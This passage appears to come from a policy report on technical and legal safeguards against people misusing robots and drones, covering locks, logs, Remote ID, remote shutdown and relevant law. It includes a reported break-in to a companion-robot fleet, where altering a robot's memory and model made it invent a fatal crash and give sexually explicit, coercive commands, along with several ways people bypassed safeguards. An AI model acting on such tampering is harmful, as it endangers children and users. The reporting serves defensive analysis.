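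These reasons are much weaker for a $5,000 humanoid in a shopping street. After Cologne, it is readily predictable that some young men will use one to harass people for an audience. The standard's wording doesn't exclude malice, so a maker could add likely abuses to its risk assessment without waiting for a new standard. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue in a similar spirit in *Humanoid Factors* that governing humanoids means asking whether a robot should act and under whose authority, as well as whether it can act safely.

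Zanella and colleagues explain that under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, a robot can no longer count as "collaborative" in itself. Only an application can, meaning a robot with a particular tool doing a particular task. This is sound engineering, because an arm that is harmless with a sponge is dangerous with a drill. But it leaves more of the assessment to whoever sets up the task, who may be the person misusing the robot.

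### Signed software and secure start-up

An owner who can replace a robot's software can delete any limit that exists only in software. To prevent this, the maker signs each software file with a secret cryptographic key, and the robot uses a matching public key to check the signature before installing the file. Secure start-up repeats the check every time the robot switches on. A small program stored permanently in the chip checks the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. In the best designs, the chain extends to the firmware that drives the motors.

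If a robot runs only software signed by its maker, the owner cannot install an unrestricted model, raise the stiffness of the joints or delete a speed limit. The owner can still misuse the robot through the joystick and the gesture menu, which are part of the official software. The maker, or anyone who steals the signing key, can lift any restriction by signing a new version. A mistake in the first program that runs at startup is worse, because nobody can correct it after manufacture. In 2018 hackers published such a mistake in the Nvidia chip inside Nintendo's Switch games console, and Nintendo could not repair the millions of consoles it had already sold.

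Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, collected 39 known attacks on humanoids and 35 defences. The attacks include tampering with firmware, and the defences include secure start-up and hardware that shows if someone has opened it. They scored three robots, SoftBank's Pepper, Unitree's G1 EDU and Agility Robotics' Digit, with results from 39.9% to 79.5%. The study is mainly about keeping attackers out, so its scores don't measure protection against operators. A robot could score well while giving its owner full system access. Unitree sells the EDU version to people who want to program the robot themselves, so an owner who wants deeper access can pay for it.

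### Logins and keys

A login can limit what each authorised person may do with a robot. On Spot, a program has to log in and obtain temporary exclusive control before it can move the robot. A hospital could let every nurse send a robot to a ward but require a physical key, kept in a supervisor's office, to drive it manually. A nurse who wanted to use the robot to frighten a patient would then have to ask for the key, steal it or find an accomplice.

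This works less well in homes, because the person who sets up the account usually has every permission and decides which ones the others get. In Taoyuan, a display on the vacuum listing everyone with access, next to a button that removed them all, would have helped the wife more than a stronger password. Many robot vacuums have a reset button that disconnects the paired phone, but it only helps people who already suspect somebody is watching.

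A badly designed login can expose every robot in a product line. In 2025 researchers disclosed that several Unitree models protected their Bluetooth set-up with the same encryption key on every robot, so anyone within range who had the key could take full control. Owners could use the same flaw to unlock their own robots.

### Detecting tools and weapons

Weapon detection is the least developed of these safeguards. A robot can estimate how much it is carrying from the load on its motors, and needs to do so anyway to keep its balance, but a rifle can weigh the same as a camera. Recoil is more distinctive, though the robot can detect it only after firing a shot. A vision model monitoring the robot's hands could recognise a knife, and the safety controller could then lower the permitted speed or keep the point away from people. This seems worth building for kitchen robots, where it would also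 prevent accidents.

Makers could also build robots that supply power and data only to approved attachments with a valid electronic identity, much as printers reject other companies' ink. That would hinder an owner who wanted the robot's own software to aim and fire a gun. It would not stop an owner from mounting a gun with its own battery and radio trigger on the same flat back that lets a robot dog carry gas detectors.

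In 2022, Boston Dynamics and other makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk. Four years later, none of these companies appears to sell a robot that stops working when someone attaches a weapon.

### Geofences and DJI's retreat

A geofence is a software limit on where a machine may go or operate. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, ran the largest experiment with geofencing and then gave up most of it.

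DJI's drones compared their satellite position with a map of forbidden areas. A drone inside a forbidden area would not take off, and one that approached an area slowed down and hovered at its edge, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. DJI introduced the system in 2013. In January 2015, after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds, the company said it would disable flights within 15.5 miles of central Washington and set no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015). Later that year it added temporary zones, such as those above forest fires, and let customers with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves (Fortune, 2015).

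DJI started replacing the barriers with warnings in parts of Europe in January 2024 and did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025. The app now alerts pilots near restricted airspace, but they can ignore it. DJI (2025) said this put control "back in the hands of the drone operators", who are legally responsible for where they fly.

Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, gave more reasons in an interview that DroneXL (2025) summarised. No regulator had required geofencing in the ten years since it began. The system "was never going to stop a bad actor", because people could get round it, for example by disabling the satellite receiver. About half of the urban area of the United States lies in controlled airspace, so someone inspecting a roof often needed permission from the aviation authority and then from DJI. A colleague recalled a search for a missing autistic child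 in bad weather, when rescuers had no time to apply for permission. But DJI could not point to a case in which someone had died because of the delay.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, replied that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had made aviation significantly safer. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules. Days before the change, a small DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, apparently in violation of a temporary flight ban, and grounded the aircraft while the fires burned. The drone's pilot later pleaded guilty, and his lawyers said that he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. The case supports both sides, since it suggests that careless pilots do depend on the geofence and that it did not always work.

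Welsh and Schulman were mostly talking about different people. Welsh is right that a fence the owner can switch off won't stop a drug cartel, but most people who fly where they shouldn't are not in a cartel, as Schulman points out. DJI could have kept the fence around prisons and airports and given rescue services a permanent exemption, which would have addressed the complaint about the missing child. DJI argues that enforcement is now easier because of remote identification, a signal that lets the authorities see which drone is flying where. But identification helps mainly after a flight has begun, and CUAS Hub notes that drones weighing less than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) are exempt in the United States.

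People are still trying to bypass these limits. *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that DJI warned in October of a pirated copy of its flight app. The copy switches off remote identification and lets drones take off in restricted zones, so DJI's own software evidently still blocks some take-offs.

Robots on the ground are harder to fence in. Satellite positioning works badly indoors, so robot vacuums navigate by their own map of the home, and the owner marks the areas to avoid on it. These virtual fences can stop a remote worker from driving the robot into the bedroom, but the owner can erase them in seconds. To restrict the owner, someone else would have to set the fence, such as a court that has ordered him to stay away from a former partner's address. Makers would have to send that address to his robot without revealing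 it to him, and if a general list of protected addresses leaked, stalkers could use it to find their victims.

### Camera shutters and recording lights

A shutter is a piece of plastic or metal that covers the lens. No software can make the camera see through a closed shutter, so it protects against the owner, the maker and an intruder alike, as long as nobody in the room opens it. A recording light warns people that the camera is on. In the stronger design, the light draws its power from the same circuit as the image sensor, so the sensor can't run while the light is off. In the weaker design, software switches the light on, so different software can leave it off during recording.

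The weaker design has failed before. In 2013 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reprogrammed the camera chip in some older Apple computers so that the camera filmed with its light off, although Apple had meant the two to work together. Even a well-wired light can be disabled with a drill. In 2025 a hobbyist was charging about $60 to disable the recording light on Meta's camera glasses, which don't record if the wearer covers the light with tape.

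A camera light wired to the sensor is less useful on a robot than on a laptop. Many robots use their cameras to avoid bumping into things, so the light would shine whenever the robot moved, and people would soon stop noticing it. Bystanders want to know whether the robot is storing the pictures or sending them to someone, but that depends on software, so the light can't show it. One solution is to give the robot a laser scanner or a very low-resolution sensor for navigation, and to keep the higher-resolution camera behind a shutter until a task requires it. Many robot vacuums already navigate by laser, but a humanoid that has to find a mug in a cupboard will need its camera much of the time.

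### The emergency stop

An emergency stop is meant to work for anyone, including people with no login. On industrial machines it is a red button on a yellow background, and pressing it cuts the power either at once or after braking the machine. Some controls stop the robot as soon as the operator lets go. This is a sensible default for remote control of a robot near people, although a malicious operator can keep holding the control.

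For a bystander, the position of the stop button matters more than its wiring. On some small humanoids, the quickest way to stop the robot is to press a combination of buttons on the remote control, which the operator holds. A girl being groped by the robot cannot use the remote, but she could use a large button on the robot's chest or back if she knew it was there and was willing to reach for it. The button would not help against spying that she hasn't noticed.

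A stop button that everyone can reach also has drawbacks. A humanoid that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button, so it needs a way to lower itself to the ground before the power cuts out. Teenagers will press the button for fun, and thieves will press it before they carry the robot away. Police will object to a robot that a gunman can switch off. These drawbacks seem acceptable for household and shop robots, because a nuisance stop does far less harm than a robot nobody can stop. Stopping a robot remotely is a separate matter, because it depends on who sends the command.

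### What a buyer can get today

Most of these safeguards are available on at least one robot, but a buyer is unlikely to find a robot that has them all. The humanoids cheap enough for teenagers to buy seem to have the fewest.

| Safeguard | On sale | Missing from the market or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Force and speed limits | Industrial arms with a separate safety controller | The same protection on low-cost humanoids, with lower limits when the hand holds a blade |
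| Signed software | Phones, games consoles and some robots | Motor limits that even the maker cannot change without outside approval |
| Logins and keys | Separate accounts and permissions on commercial robots | Home robots that need a second person's consent for live viewing |
| Tool and weapon detection | Estimates of the weight a robot is carrying | Refusal to move with a weapon attached |
| Geofences | Warnings on drones and no-go areas on vacuums | Boundaries for ground robots that the owner cannot erase |
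| Shutters and lights | Laptops, smart displays and camera glasses | A robot light that distinguishes recording from navigation and that software cannot fake |
| Emergency stop | Industrial robots and some mobile ones | A stop that any bystander can find and reach, on every robot used in public |

### Whether a determined owner makes the limits pointless

The main objection to all of these limits is that the owner has the robot at home, with tools and as much time as he likes. He can cover a light, replace a circuit board or bolt on something the robot's software never detects. Welsh's argument about bad actors is a version of this objection, and it is largely correct for the most dangerous operators. An army or a cartel can hire engineers, and a maker can sign any software it wants.

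The usual reply is that requiring more effort and skill stops casual misuse. The known cases support this reasonably well, since neither the husband in Taoyuan nor most of the abusers in Freed's interviews needed any technical skill. If the vacuum's app had blocked live viewing until someone in the flat agreed, the husband would have needed another method, and many people would have given up or calmed down at that point. Impulsive people are also the most likely to hurt somebody in a household.

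But one skilled person can defeat a limit once and share the result, which weakens the reply, because it depends on everyone having to do the work themselves. The pirated drone app let people download what would otherwise have taken a programmer. Hardware limits hold up better because someone has to open each machine, and the hobbyist's $60 charge at least applied to each pair of glasses. A maker who wants a limit to last should therefore put it in a separate safety controller or in the wiring, and use software only for limits that have to change.

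Even a limit that fails may leave useful evidence. If an owner had to install a pirated app or cut a wire before his robot could harass someone, he will find it harder to call the harassment an accident. For police trying to show intent, as they were in Cologne, that evidence could matter as much as the limit itself.

### What the locks cost owners

If a robot accepts only parts and software that carry the maker's signature, an independent workshop can't replace a worn knee joint without the maker's help, and the maker can charge what it likes. The owner is even worse off if the maker goes out of business. In December 2024 Embodied, which made Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working without its servers. It later released software that let owners run the robots themselves, but a company that goes bankrupt suddenly may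 not have time to do this.

Researchers need access as well. People who took robots apart and examined their software found the Unitree key, and a maker with a perfect lock could have kept the flaw secret. Universities also need to change the software closest to the motors to alter how robots walk and grip. Some owners unlock their robots for better privacy, which protects them from misuse by the maker. A free program called Valetudo lets people run certain robot vacuums without the maker's servers, so no map of the home leaves the building, but on most models they must first break the maker's lock.

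Makers could reduce these drawbacks by locking only the safety controller and leaving the main computer open to the owner. The controller could hold a short list of limits on force and speed, and changing them would require keys from both the maker and an independent body. Repair shops could replace any part, provided the controller then passed a published test. Universities could buy versions without the limits for laboratory use, as they already buy other dangerous equipment. Owners would keep most of their freedom to modify the robot, and a robot with an altered model still couldn't punch hard. It could still grope, follow and film people, because those acts need no more force or speed than ordinary housework.

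## Tracing misuse and stopping a robot remotely

When the limits built into a robot fail to prevent misuse, a log of who gave which commands can help the police or a court identify the person responsible, and a remote shutdown command can stop the robot. Both safeguards can also be used to do harm. A stalker could use a detailed log to learn what happens in a home, and a maker could shut down the robots of customers it is in a dispute with.

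### What the log has to contain

Most robots already keep some kind of event log, a time-stamped record of commands, sensor readings and actions. Engineers mainly want it for finding faults, so it may show that a joint overheated but not whose phone sent the command. In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder.

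To trace misuse, such a recorder would need to log which account sent each command, and from which phone, handheld remote or office computer. This has to include commands from staff at the maker and the fleet company, who could otherwise look through the cameras or change a setting without leaving any sign that the owner can find. The recorder should also log whether each command came from a live joystick, a stored gesture, a developer's program or the AI model. Investigators will want to know when somebody added a stored gesture and from which account.

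The log should also identify the software, including the model, its standing instructions and the firmware. An investigator could then tell whether the owner had replaced the model or the maker had pushed an update shortly before the incident. The log should also record the intended and actual angle of each joint, the robot's tilt, and any contact with a person or object.

Motion data take up little space. Suppose a humanoid has 26 joints and records the target angle, actual angle, speed and turning force of each one 100 times a second, at four bytes per number. That comes to 26 × 4 × 4 × 100 = 41,600 bytes a second, or about 150 megabytes an hour, so a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold more than 400 hours. If the log doesn't state how somebody controlled the robot, the motion data can also show this, because a stored gesture sends the arms nearly the same sequence of targets every time,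 while a person's joystick movements vary.

### Making the log hard to alter

An owner who has misused a robot has an obvious reason to edit its log, and a maker whose update injured somebody has one too. The usual protection is to link the records together. Whenever the robot adds a record, it calculates a new fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is a hash function. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number, and gives a completely different number if a single character changes. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every record before it. Someone who deletes the command sent at 23:41 also has to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the deletion.

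A separate chip then signs each fingerprint, as a maker signs its software. The signing key never leaves the chip, so an owner who has altered the log can't produce valid new signatures. The chip must sign each position in the log only once, or software under the owner's control could send it the altered version to sign.

The robot can also send its latest fingerprint to an outside party at regular intervals, for example every ten minutes. The outside party learns only that the robot was switched on, since nobody can work out the records from the fingerprint. But if the owner or the maker later changes any record made before a fingerprint was sent, the records will no longer match that fingerprint. This protects the owner from a maker that knows the signing key.

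A signature shows that nobody has changed a record since the chip signed it, but not that the record was true. An owner with full system access could feed the recorder false commands, so the recorder should take its readings directly from the radio and the wiring to the motors. The owner could also get rid of the whole robot, in which case only copies of the log stored elsewhere would survive. A missing log is weak evidence of guilt because honest owners lose and break robots too.

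### What a log would settle after a street assault

Suppose a humanoid walks into a woman outside a restaurant, touches her and makes sexual gestures. Its owner and a friend are standing nearby, and the owner says that the robot swerved to avoid a passer-by. The police seize the robot and find these entries, which are invented:

| Time | Entry | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Four days earlier | Owner's phone installs a new gesture | Somebody prepared the movement in advance |
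| 23:41:02 | Handheld remote sends "forward"; obstacle avoidance is off | The robot did not swerve by itself |
| 23:41:06 | Right hand meets resistance of 30 newtons | The hand touched something at the time the woman gives |
| 23:41:09 | Owner's phone starts the new gesture | Somebody chose the gesture after the collision |
| 23:41:31 | Handheld remote sends "stop" | Somebody could have stopped the robot sooner |

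On this evidence, the owner could hardly blame the robot. But a log can also help an honest owner. If this one instead showed obstacle avoidance changing the robot's path while nobody touched the controls, it would support the owner's account of the collision, though not of the gesture.

The Cologne police could have learned from a reliable log, within hours of seizing the robot, whether someone had been steering it live. They were still investigating that days later, according to McKay's *German Police Investigating If Teens Were Piloting Robot That Groped 16-Year-Old Girl* (2026). The log would not show which of the two young men was holding the phone. A fingerprint reader on the remote would narrow that down, and footage from people in the street might too. The log also would not show what they intended, although a gesture that somebody installed four days earlier is fairly good evidence.

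### Drone Remote ID

A log helps only once investigators have the robot or know whose it is. In Cologne, the owner was easy to identify because they were walking beside the robot, but drone pilots are often out of sight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires most drones to transmit Remote ID, a radio signal that works like a number plate. The rule took effect for pilots in September 2023, but the agency delayed enforcement until March 2024.

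According to *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a drone with built-in Remote ID must send a serial number or temporary session number; its position, altitude and velocity; the control station's position and altitude; the time; and any emergency. The control station's position is the most useful for tracing misuse, because the pilot is normally there. That position must be accurate to within 100 feet (30 metres), and the drone must send an update every second, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a university alliance for the FAA. Owners of older drones can add a small transmitter, which sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position.

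Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match its number to a name, which it may give to police and security agencies. ASSURE cites an estimated range of about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) in built-up areas and 7 (13 km) in the countryside. If no receiver is in range, the signal leaves no record. The FAA first proposed that drones also report over the internet, but dropped the idea because of technical problems and public opposition.

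Police were slow to benefit from Remote ID. GAO's *Drones* (2024), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that local police forces knew little about it. To learn who owned a drone, they had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who had many other duties and typically answered within 48 hours. But most drone flights last less than 35 minutes, according to ASSURE.

The lookup has since improved. GAO reports that by January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users retrieve registration data directly, and that in March the FAA showed state and local police an application for viewing nearby drones' data. The Justice Department chose not to take part. The Department of Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app by August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open.

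Nobody seems to know what share of drone flights comply with Remote ID rules, because a receiver can't count the drones that transmit nothing. Two counts looked at registrations instead. In April 2025, 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to ASSURE. Rupprecht Law, an American law practice, checked 7,459 registrations of drones from four makers and found that 62% had serial numbers that did not match a declaration of built-in Remote ID. Almost none of those matched an add-on transmitter either. Some of the mismatches could be typing errors, and the practice asked readers to check its work.

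DJI makes more than 96% of the drones that receivers detect, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. This suggests Remote ID works mainly when the maker builds it in and the owner doesn't have to do anything. It also means the system depends heavily on DJI's software, and the pirated copy of DJI's flight app switches the signal off.

The FAA has imposed few penalties. FAA (2026) lists fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 flights between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots in 2025. Its examples involve wildfires, stadiums, crowds and restricted airspace, and none involves stalking or a missing Remote ID signal. Since January 2026 the agency has had to take legal action whenever a flight endangers the public, enters restricted airspace or helps someone commit another crime.

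In April it added a faster procedure, in which first-time offenders can pay a reduced fine within ten days if they give up their right to appeal. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) excludes armed drones and flights that involve crimes such as assault or harassment, so the cases closest to operator misuse still go through the slower procedure. Such cases can end in a conviction, as one did after a woman in Rockingham County, Virginia, fought back against a drone stalker, according to Police1's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* (2025).

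A determined pilot can avoid identification by disabling the signal, flying a drone light enough to be exempt, or moving one add-on transmitter between several drones. People can also broadcast false positions, because the standard signal doesn't prove who sent it. *TBRD* (2025) proposes a way to authenticate the messages. The drone attaches a code made with a secret key and reveals the key later, so a receiver can check the earlier message but a forger learns the key too late to use it. In the researchers' tests, this cut signing time from 1.2 seconds with an ordinary digital signature to 10 milliseconds, which matters because a drone has to transmit every second.

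Security teams that expect serious offenders use detection equipment rather than rely on pilots to identify themselves. By 4 July 2026, the FBI and its partners had seized more than 600 drones from restricted airspace around the football World Cup. TechRadar's *The FBI has seized over 600 drones around World Cup matches* attributes the seizures to radio detection, radar and dedicated enforcement teams.

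Remote ID is therefore a decent model for tracing owners who are careless or act on impulse, but not criminals who prepare. If a stranger's delivery robot followed someone home, a similar signal would help her, provided she could record the robot's number and the police could look it up quickly. China has proposed a tamper-proof identifier for humanoid robots, which could serve the same purpose.

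### The cost in privacy

Strangers can also use Remote ID to find the pilot. An angry neighbour can pick up the signal as easily as the police can, and in the 2025 data that Unmanned Airspace summarises, 58% of readings came from drones less than 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) from their pilots. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency and privacy in these broadcasts, and notes that regulators haven't yet adopted a standard that protects privacy. A constant broadcast from a household robot would be worse, because burglars could use it to find homes that contain an expensive machine. Printing a number on the robot and having it transmit a signal only outdoors would achieve most of the benefit.

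The log is more intrusive than the broadcast. Even without video, it would show when people get up, which rooms they use and when nobody is at home. Courts and police will ask for it in cases unrelated to misuse of the robot. Fradella and colleagues describe a murder case in Arkansas in which prosecutors sought recordings from the suspect's Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Owners may reasonably dislike buying a robot whose log could be used as evidence against them, and guests never agreed to the logging.

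In an abusive household, who can read the log matters more than what the law says about it. If the main account holder can read it, as the husband in Taoyuan would have been able to, the log becomes another way to watch a partner. But the partner needs to read some of it, particularly the list of people who have looked through the camera. Makers could show that list to everyone in the home and encrypt the rest, so that opening the rest requires one key from the household and another from a court or an independent body.

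Recording commands and motion but not video would remove much of the remaining risk while keeping the evidence needed to settle most disputes about control. The robot could hold a few minutes of video in memory and save it only after a collision or when someone presses the stop button. Neither event would happen if someone quietly used the robot to spy, but a log of who opened the live view would be better evidence of that than more video.

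Deciding how long to keep the log is harder. Victims of assault usually report it within days, so a month might be enough for those cases. A pattern of stalking may become clear only after several months. EU law sets minimum periods for some AI logs. A sensible compromise would be to delete detailed motion data quickly and keep the much smaller record of accounts, software changes and camera access for a year or more. Police and courts would also need a fast way to order that all the robot's data be preserved.

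### How a remote shutdown works

A remote shutdown would do little to help the woman outside the restaurant. The assault would be over by the time she had called the police and they had reached whoever could shut the robot down. A large stop button on the robot would have helped her more. Remote shutdown is more useful when a robot is misused for days, when it is stolen, or when someone has gained control of many robots at once.

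The robot has to be able to verify who sent a stop message. The message should contain the robot's number, the command, a counter that rises with each message, and a signature made with the switch-holder's secret key. The robot checks the signature with a public key stored in its hardware. It then checks the number, so that a message for one robot can't stop another, and the counter, so that a recorded message can't be reused. After stopping, it returns a signed receipt. The safety controller should do all of this, because an owner who can change the main software could otherwise delete the checks.

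A stop command can't reach a robot that is offline, and an owner who expects one can remove the SIM card. A safeguard that works offline is a permit that expires, after which the robot stops working. If each permit lasts 24 hours and the robot fetches a new one every 12, a robot that loses its connection will keep working for 12 to 24 hours. An abusive owner therefore gets at most one more day, and a server failure of less than 12 hours won't stop any robots. The robot also needs a clock that the owner can't turn back.

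Shorter permits would stop an abuser sooner but would make every robot more dependent on the network. A robot under live remote control should halt if it loses its connection for even a second, because nobody is steering it, but a robot vacuum in a cottage with no internet should work for months. If a maker goes bankrupt and nobody else can issue permits, every robot it has sold will shut down when its permit expires.

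A robot also has to be stopped safely, because cutting its power can make it fall. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres as it topples releases about 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules. That is more than 300 times the 1.6 joules that a chest absorbs at the ISO limit for a brief blow. The floor would absorb much of the energy, but a small child underneath could still die. A walking robot should therefore stop its task, put down what it is carrying and lower itself to the ground before cutting the power. If it is holding a patient or standing on a staircase, it should keep holding on and call for help. A drone has to land before its power is cut.

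Agility Robotics' new warehouse humanoid, Digit 5, crouches when people come near (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). The same posture would suit a remote stop. Makers should test the stop at the worst possible moment, because someone who steals the key may choose that moment.

### Stolen harvesters and locked trains

The best-known success of remote shutdown involved farm machines. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer, CNN reported. They moved some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,100 km away. The dealer's side could track the machines by GPS, and those who took the combine harvesters couldn't start them because somebody had locked them remotely.

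The account came mainly from a local businessman whom CNN did not name, who also said the thieves were looking for someone to bypass the lock. Even if they failed, they could have sold the machines for parts. The lock did not get the machines back to the dealer, but it probably made the theft much less profitable.

Many people cheered, but some American farmers saw a warning that a company able to lock a harvester in Chechnya might also be able to lock one in Iowa. Farmers in the US had complained for years that they could not fully repair their own tractors without software that Deere reserved for its dealers, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company over these repair restrictions. In the Chechen case, at least, Deere had used the remote lock, or allowed a dealer to use it, against people who had clearly stolen the machines.

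The Polish train maker Newag faces a more serious accusation. Some of its Impuls trains stopped working after rival workshops had serviced them. One of the workshops, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired the security group Dragon Sector to find out why. The group reported finding code that locked a train under certain conditions, such as when its satellite position showed that it had been standing at a competitor's workshop. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025) describes the alleged mechanism as "parts-pairing", in which software disables the train unless the maker has authorised the repair.

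Newag denies the allegations, calling them slander and part of an illegal publicity campaign by its competitors, according to The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag*. It also wanted the repaired trains taken out of service on safety grounds. In 2024 it sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) reported in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*.

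The case opened on 28 August 2024, with Newag demanding almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). According to a post on mjd.id.au (2024), Newag accepts in its claim that the experts did not change the software in the trains' controllers. That makes it harder to argue that the experts planted the locks, although it doesn't establish who did. The copyright dispute depends partly on whether the experts were allowed to copy and decompile the software. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may do this to correct errors, but Newag says that neither SPS nor the experts had a licence. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Newag put the locks there.

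If the experts are right, the locks needed no remote message, because the rule was already stored in the train. A ban on remote access would not have prevented them, and a railway could have discovered them only by examining the code or by noticing that trains broke down at suspicious times. For a buyer of robots, the two cases differ mainly in whose interests the person controlling the shutdown served. The technology that left a thief in Chechnya with unusable equipment could also disable a hospital's robots if the hospital sends them to an independent repair shop.

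### What a weak central channel risks

A shutdown message needs a route into every robot, and makers will be tempted to use the connection that already carries updates and conversations. In October 2026 an investigation by The Verge showed how badly such a connection can fail. Security researcher Sammy Azdoufal had found a way into the systems of Energize Lab, which makes a small companion robot called Eiliko. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could read 13 million conversations, about 190 for each robot in what appeared to be the whole active fleet. More than 31,000 of the user profiles belonged to children.

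He could also change a robot's behavior remotely. On a reporter's own Eiliko, he altered the robot's memory and its model's responses. The robot then called the reporter by the wrong name, invented a fatal car crash involving both parents and argued that the Earth is flat. It still advised against getting into a stranger's car, so some of the model's training had survived. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. It had earlier told the reporter, "Your secrets are safe with me." *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (Boero, 2026) also used that promise in its headline.

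Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes on every robot at once. He demonstrated them on only one, and a real attack might have run into obstacles, but the claim is plausible because he could already read conversations from across the fleet. An attacker could use an Eiliko to frighten a child or give her terrible advice, and could use a humanoid with the same weakness to hit her.

This was a failure of security against outsiders, but it also shows how much power people inside such a company may have, since an employee with the same access would not have needed to find a weakness. A shutdown channel should therefore be separate from the one that carries conversations and updates, use different keys and accept almost no commands besides "stop". Someone who broke into it could still do harm by halting the robots, but could not steer them or speak through them.

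### Who should hold the switch

| Holder | Works well against | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Thieves, intruders and remote workers who misbehave | Protection for an abusive owner, and control over relatives who depend on the robot |
| Maker | Attacks on a whole fleet | Pressure over repairs and payments, misuse by staff, and orders from governments |
| Court | Owners with a proven record of abuse | Delay, and political use where judges are not independent |
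| Several parties jointly | A single corrupt or careless holder | Delay, and secret agreement between the holders |

Every owner should have a remote stop switch, because it costs little and protects against most outsiders. It doesn't prevent misuse by the owner and can even enable it, for instance if a man turns off the robot that his disabled wife needs to get out of bed. Anyone who relies on a robot for care should be able to restart it without the account holder's permission.

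The maker can act fastest and is likely to be the first to notice a problem across a fleet. It also has the most to gain from abusing a remote off switch. It could disable robots whose owners miss a payment or use an independent repairer, and call it a safety measure. Its home government could also order it to switch off robots abroad.

A court has a better claim to disable someone's property over their objection, because it can hear both sides and order the robot restored if the shutdown was a mistake. But a victim of stalking may need help the same evening, and a court in Germany has little power over a company in Shenzhen. Giving the police their own switch would be quicker, but they might use it to disable a journalist's camera drone at a protest.

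Joint control means that the robot obeys a shutdown message only if enough of the holders have signed it. Suppose that the maker, a court and an independent safety body each have a key, and that any two are enough. If each holder independently does something with probability q, the chance that at least two of them do is

P = 3q²(1 − q) + q³

If a shutdown requires two of three keyholders to sign, and each has a 5% chance of signing a wrongful one, the chance of a wrongful shutdown going through is 0.7%. If each has a 90% chance of responding to a genuine emergency within an hour, the chance that at least two respond is 97%. By these invented figures, requiring two keys out of three is both safer and more dependable than relying on one. Requiring all three would almost eliminate wrongful shutdowns, but genuine ones would succeed within the hour only 73% of the time.

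This calculation is weakest in its assumption that the key holders are independent. A government that controls the courts and can threaten the maker effectively has two keys. The holders would need to be in different institutions, and preferably in different countries, which many governments would reject.

The number of signatures could also depend on how much harm a wrongful stop would do. The maker might be able to pause one robot for up to an hour with only its own signature, as long as it tells the owner why. A longer stop would need a second signature. So would disabling a whole fleet, except for a brief emergency pause that ends automatically. Robots that support patients would go into a safe holding mode. The robot should record every use of the switch in a log that the owner can read, so that there is evidence if a company stops robots after independent repairs.

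None of this would be easy to apply to an army. The fear of a shutdown during an operation has already counted against Anthropic in court, and generals would object even more strongly to a robot that a supplier could switch off. A shutdown key held by a legislature or a court would be a more legitimate check on a commander planning a coup, but he could have the receivers disconnected. Permits that expire would solve that problem, because disconnected robots would stop within a day. But an enemy could then disable the army by cutting its communications for a day, so armies will probably accept such permits only for robots stationed at home, if at all.

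## Rules on what people may do with robots

Identifying who misused a robot helps only if a law forbids what that person did, and usually one does. Someone who makes a robot punch a neighbour has committed an assault, even though assault laws weren't written with robots in mind, and the neighbour can also sue. But older laws fit some kinds of operator misuse badly, so a few legislatures have considered rules specifically for robots, and makers have added their own in contracts and pledges.

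### What existing law covers

Courts have long held people responsible for assaults they commit with an object or an animal. Under English law, sexual assault can involve touching someone with any object, so an operator who deliberately gropes somebody with a robot's hand is in the same position as one who uses his own. German law is less clear, because its offence of sexual harassment requires someone to touch the victim "physically" and it's uncertain whether touching through a machine counts. This may be why the Cologne police are investigating an insult instead.

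An operator who deliberately continues a robot's contact with someone may commit an assault even if the first movement was an accident. In the late 1960s, an English court upheld the assault conviction of a driver who had stopped with a wheel on a policeman's foot, possibly by mistake, and then refused to move. The court reasoned that leaving the car there was part of one continuing act, which became an assault once he did it on purpose. By the same reasoning, an owner whose robot bumps into a woman by mistake commits an assault if he then deliberately keeps it pressed against her.

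**Harassment** usually requires repeated acts. English law requires conduct on at least two occasions, and Massachusetts courts require at least three acts against the same person. A stalker who sends his robot after a former partner every evening meets either test, but a prankster who uses one to frighten twenty strangers once each may not.

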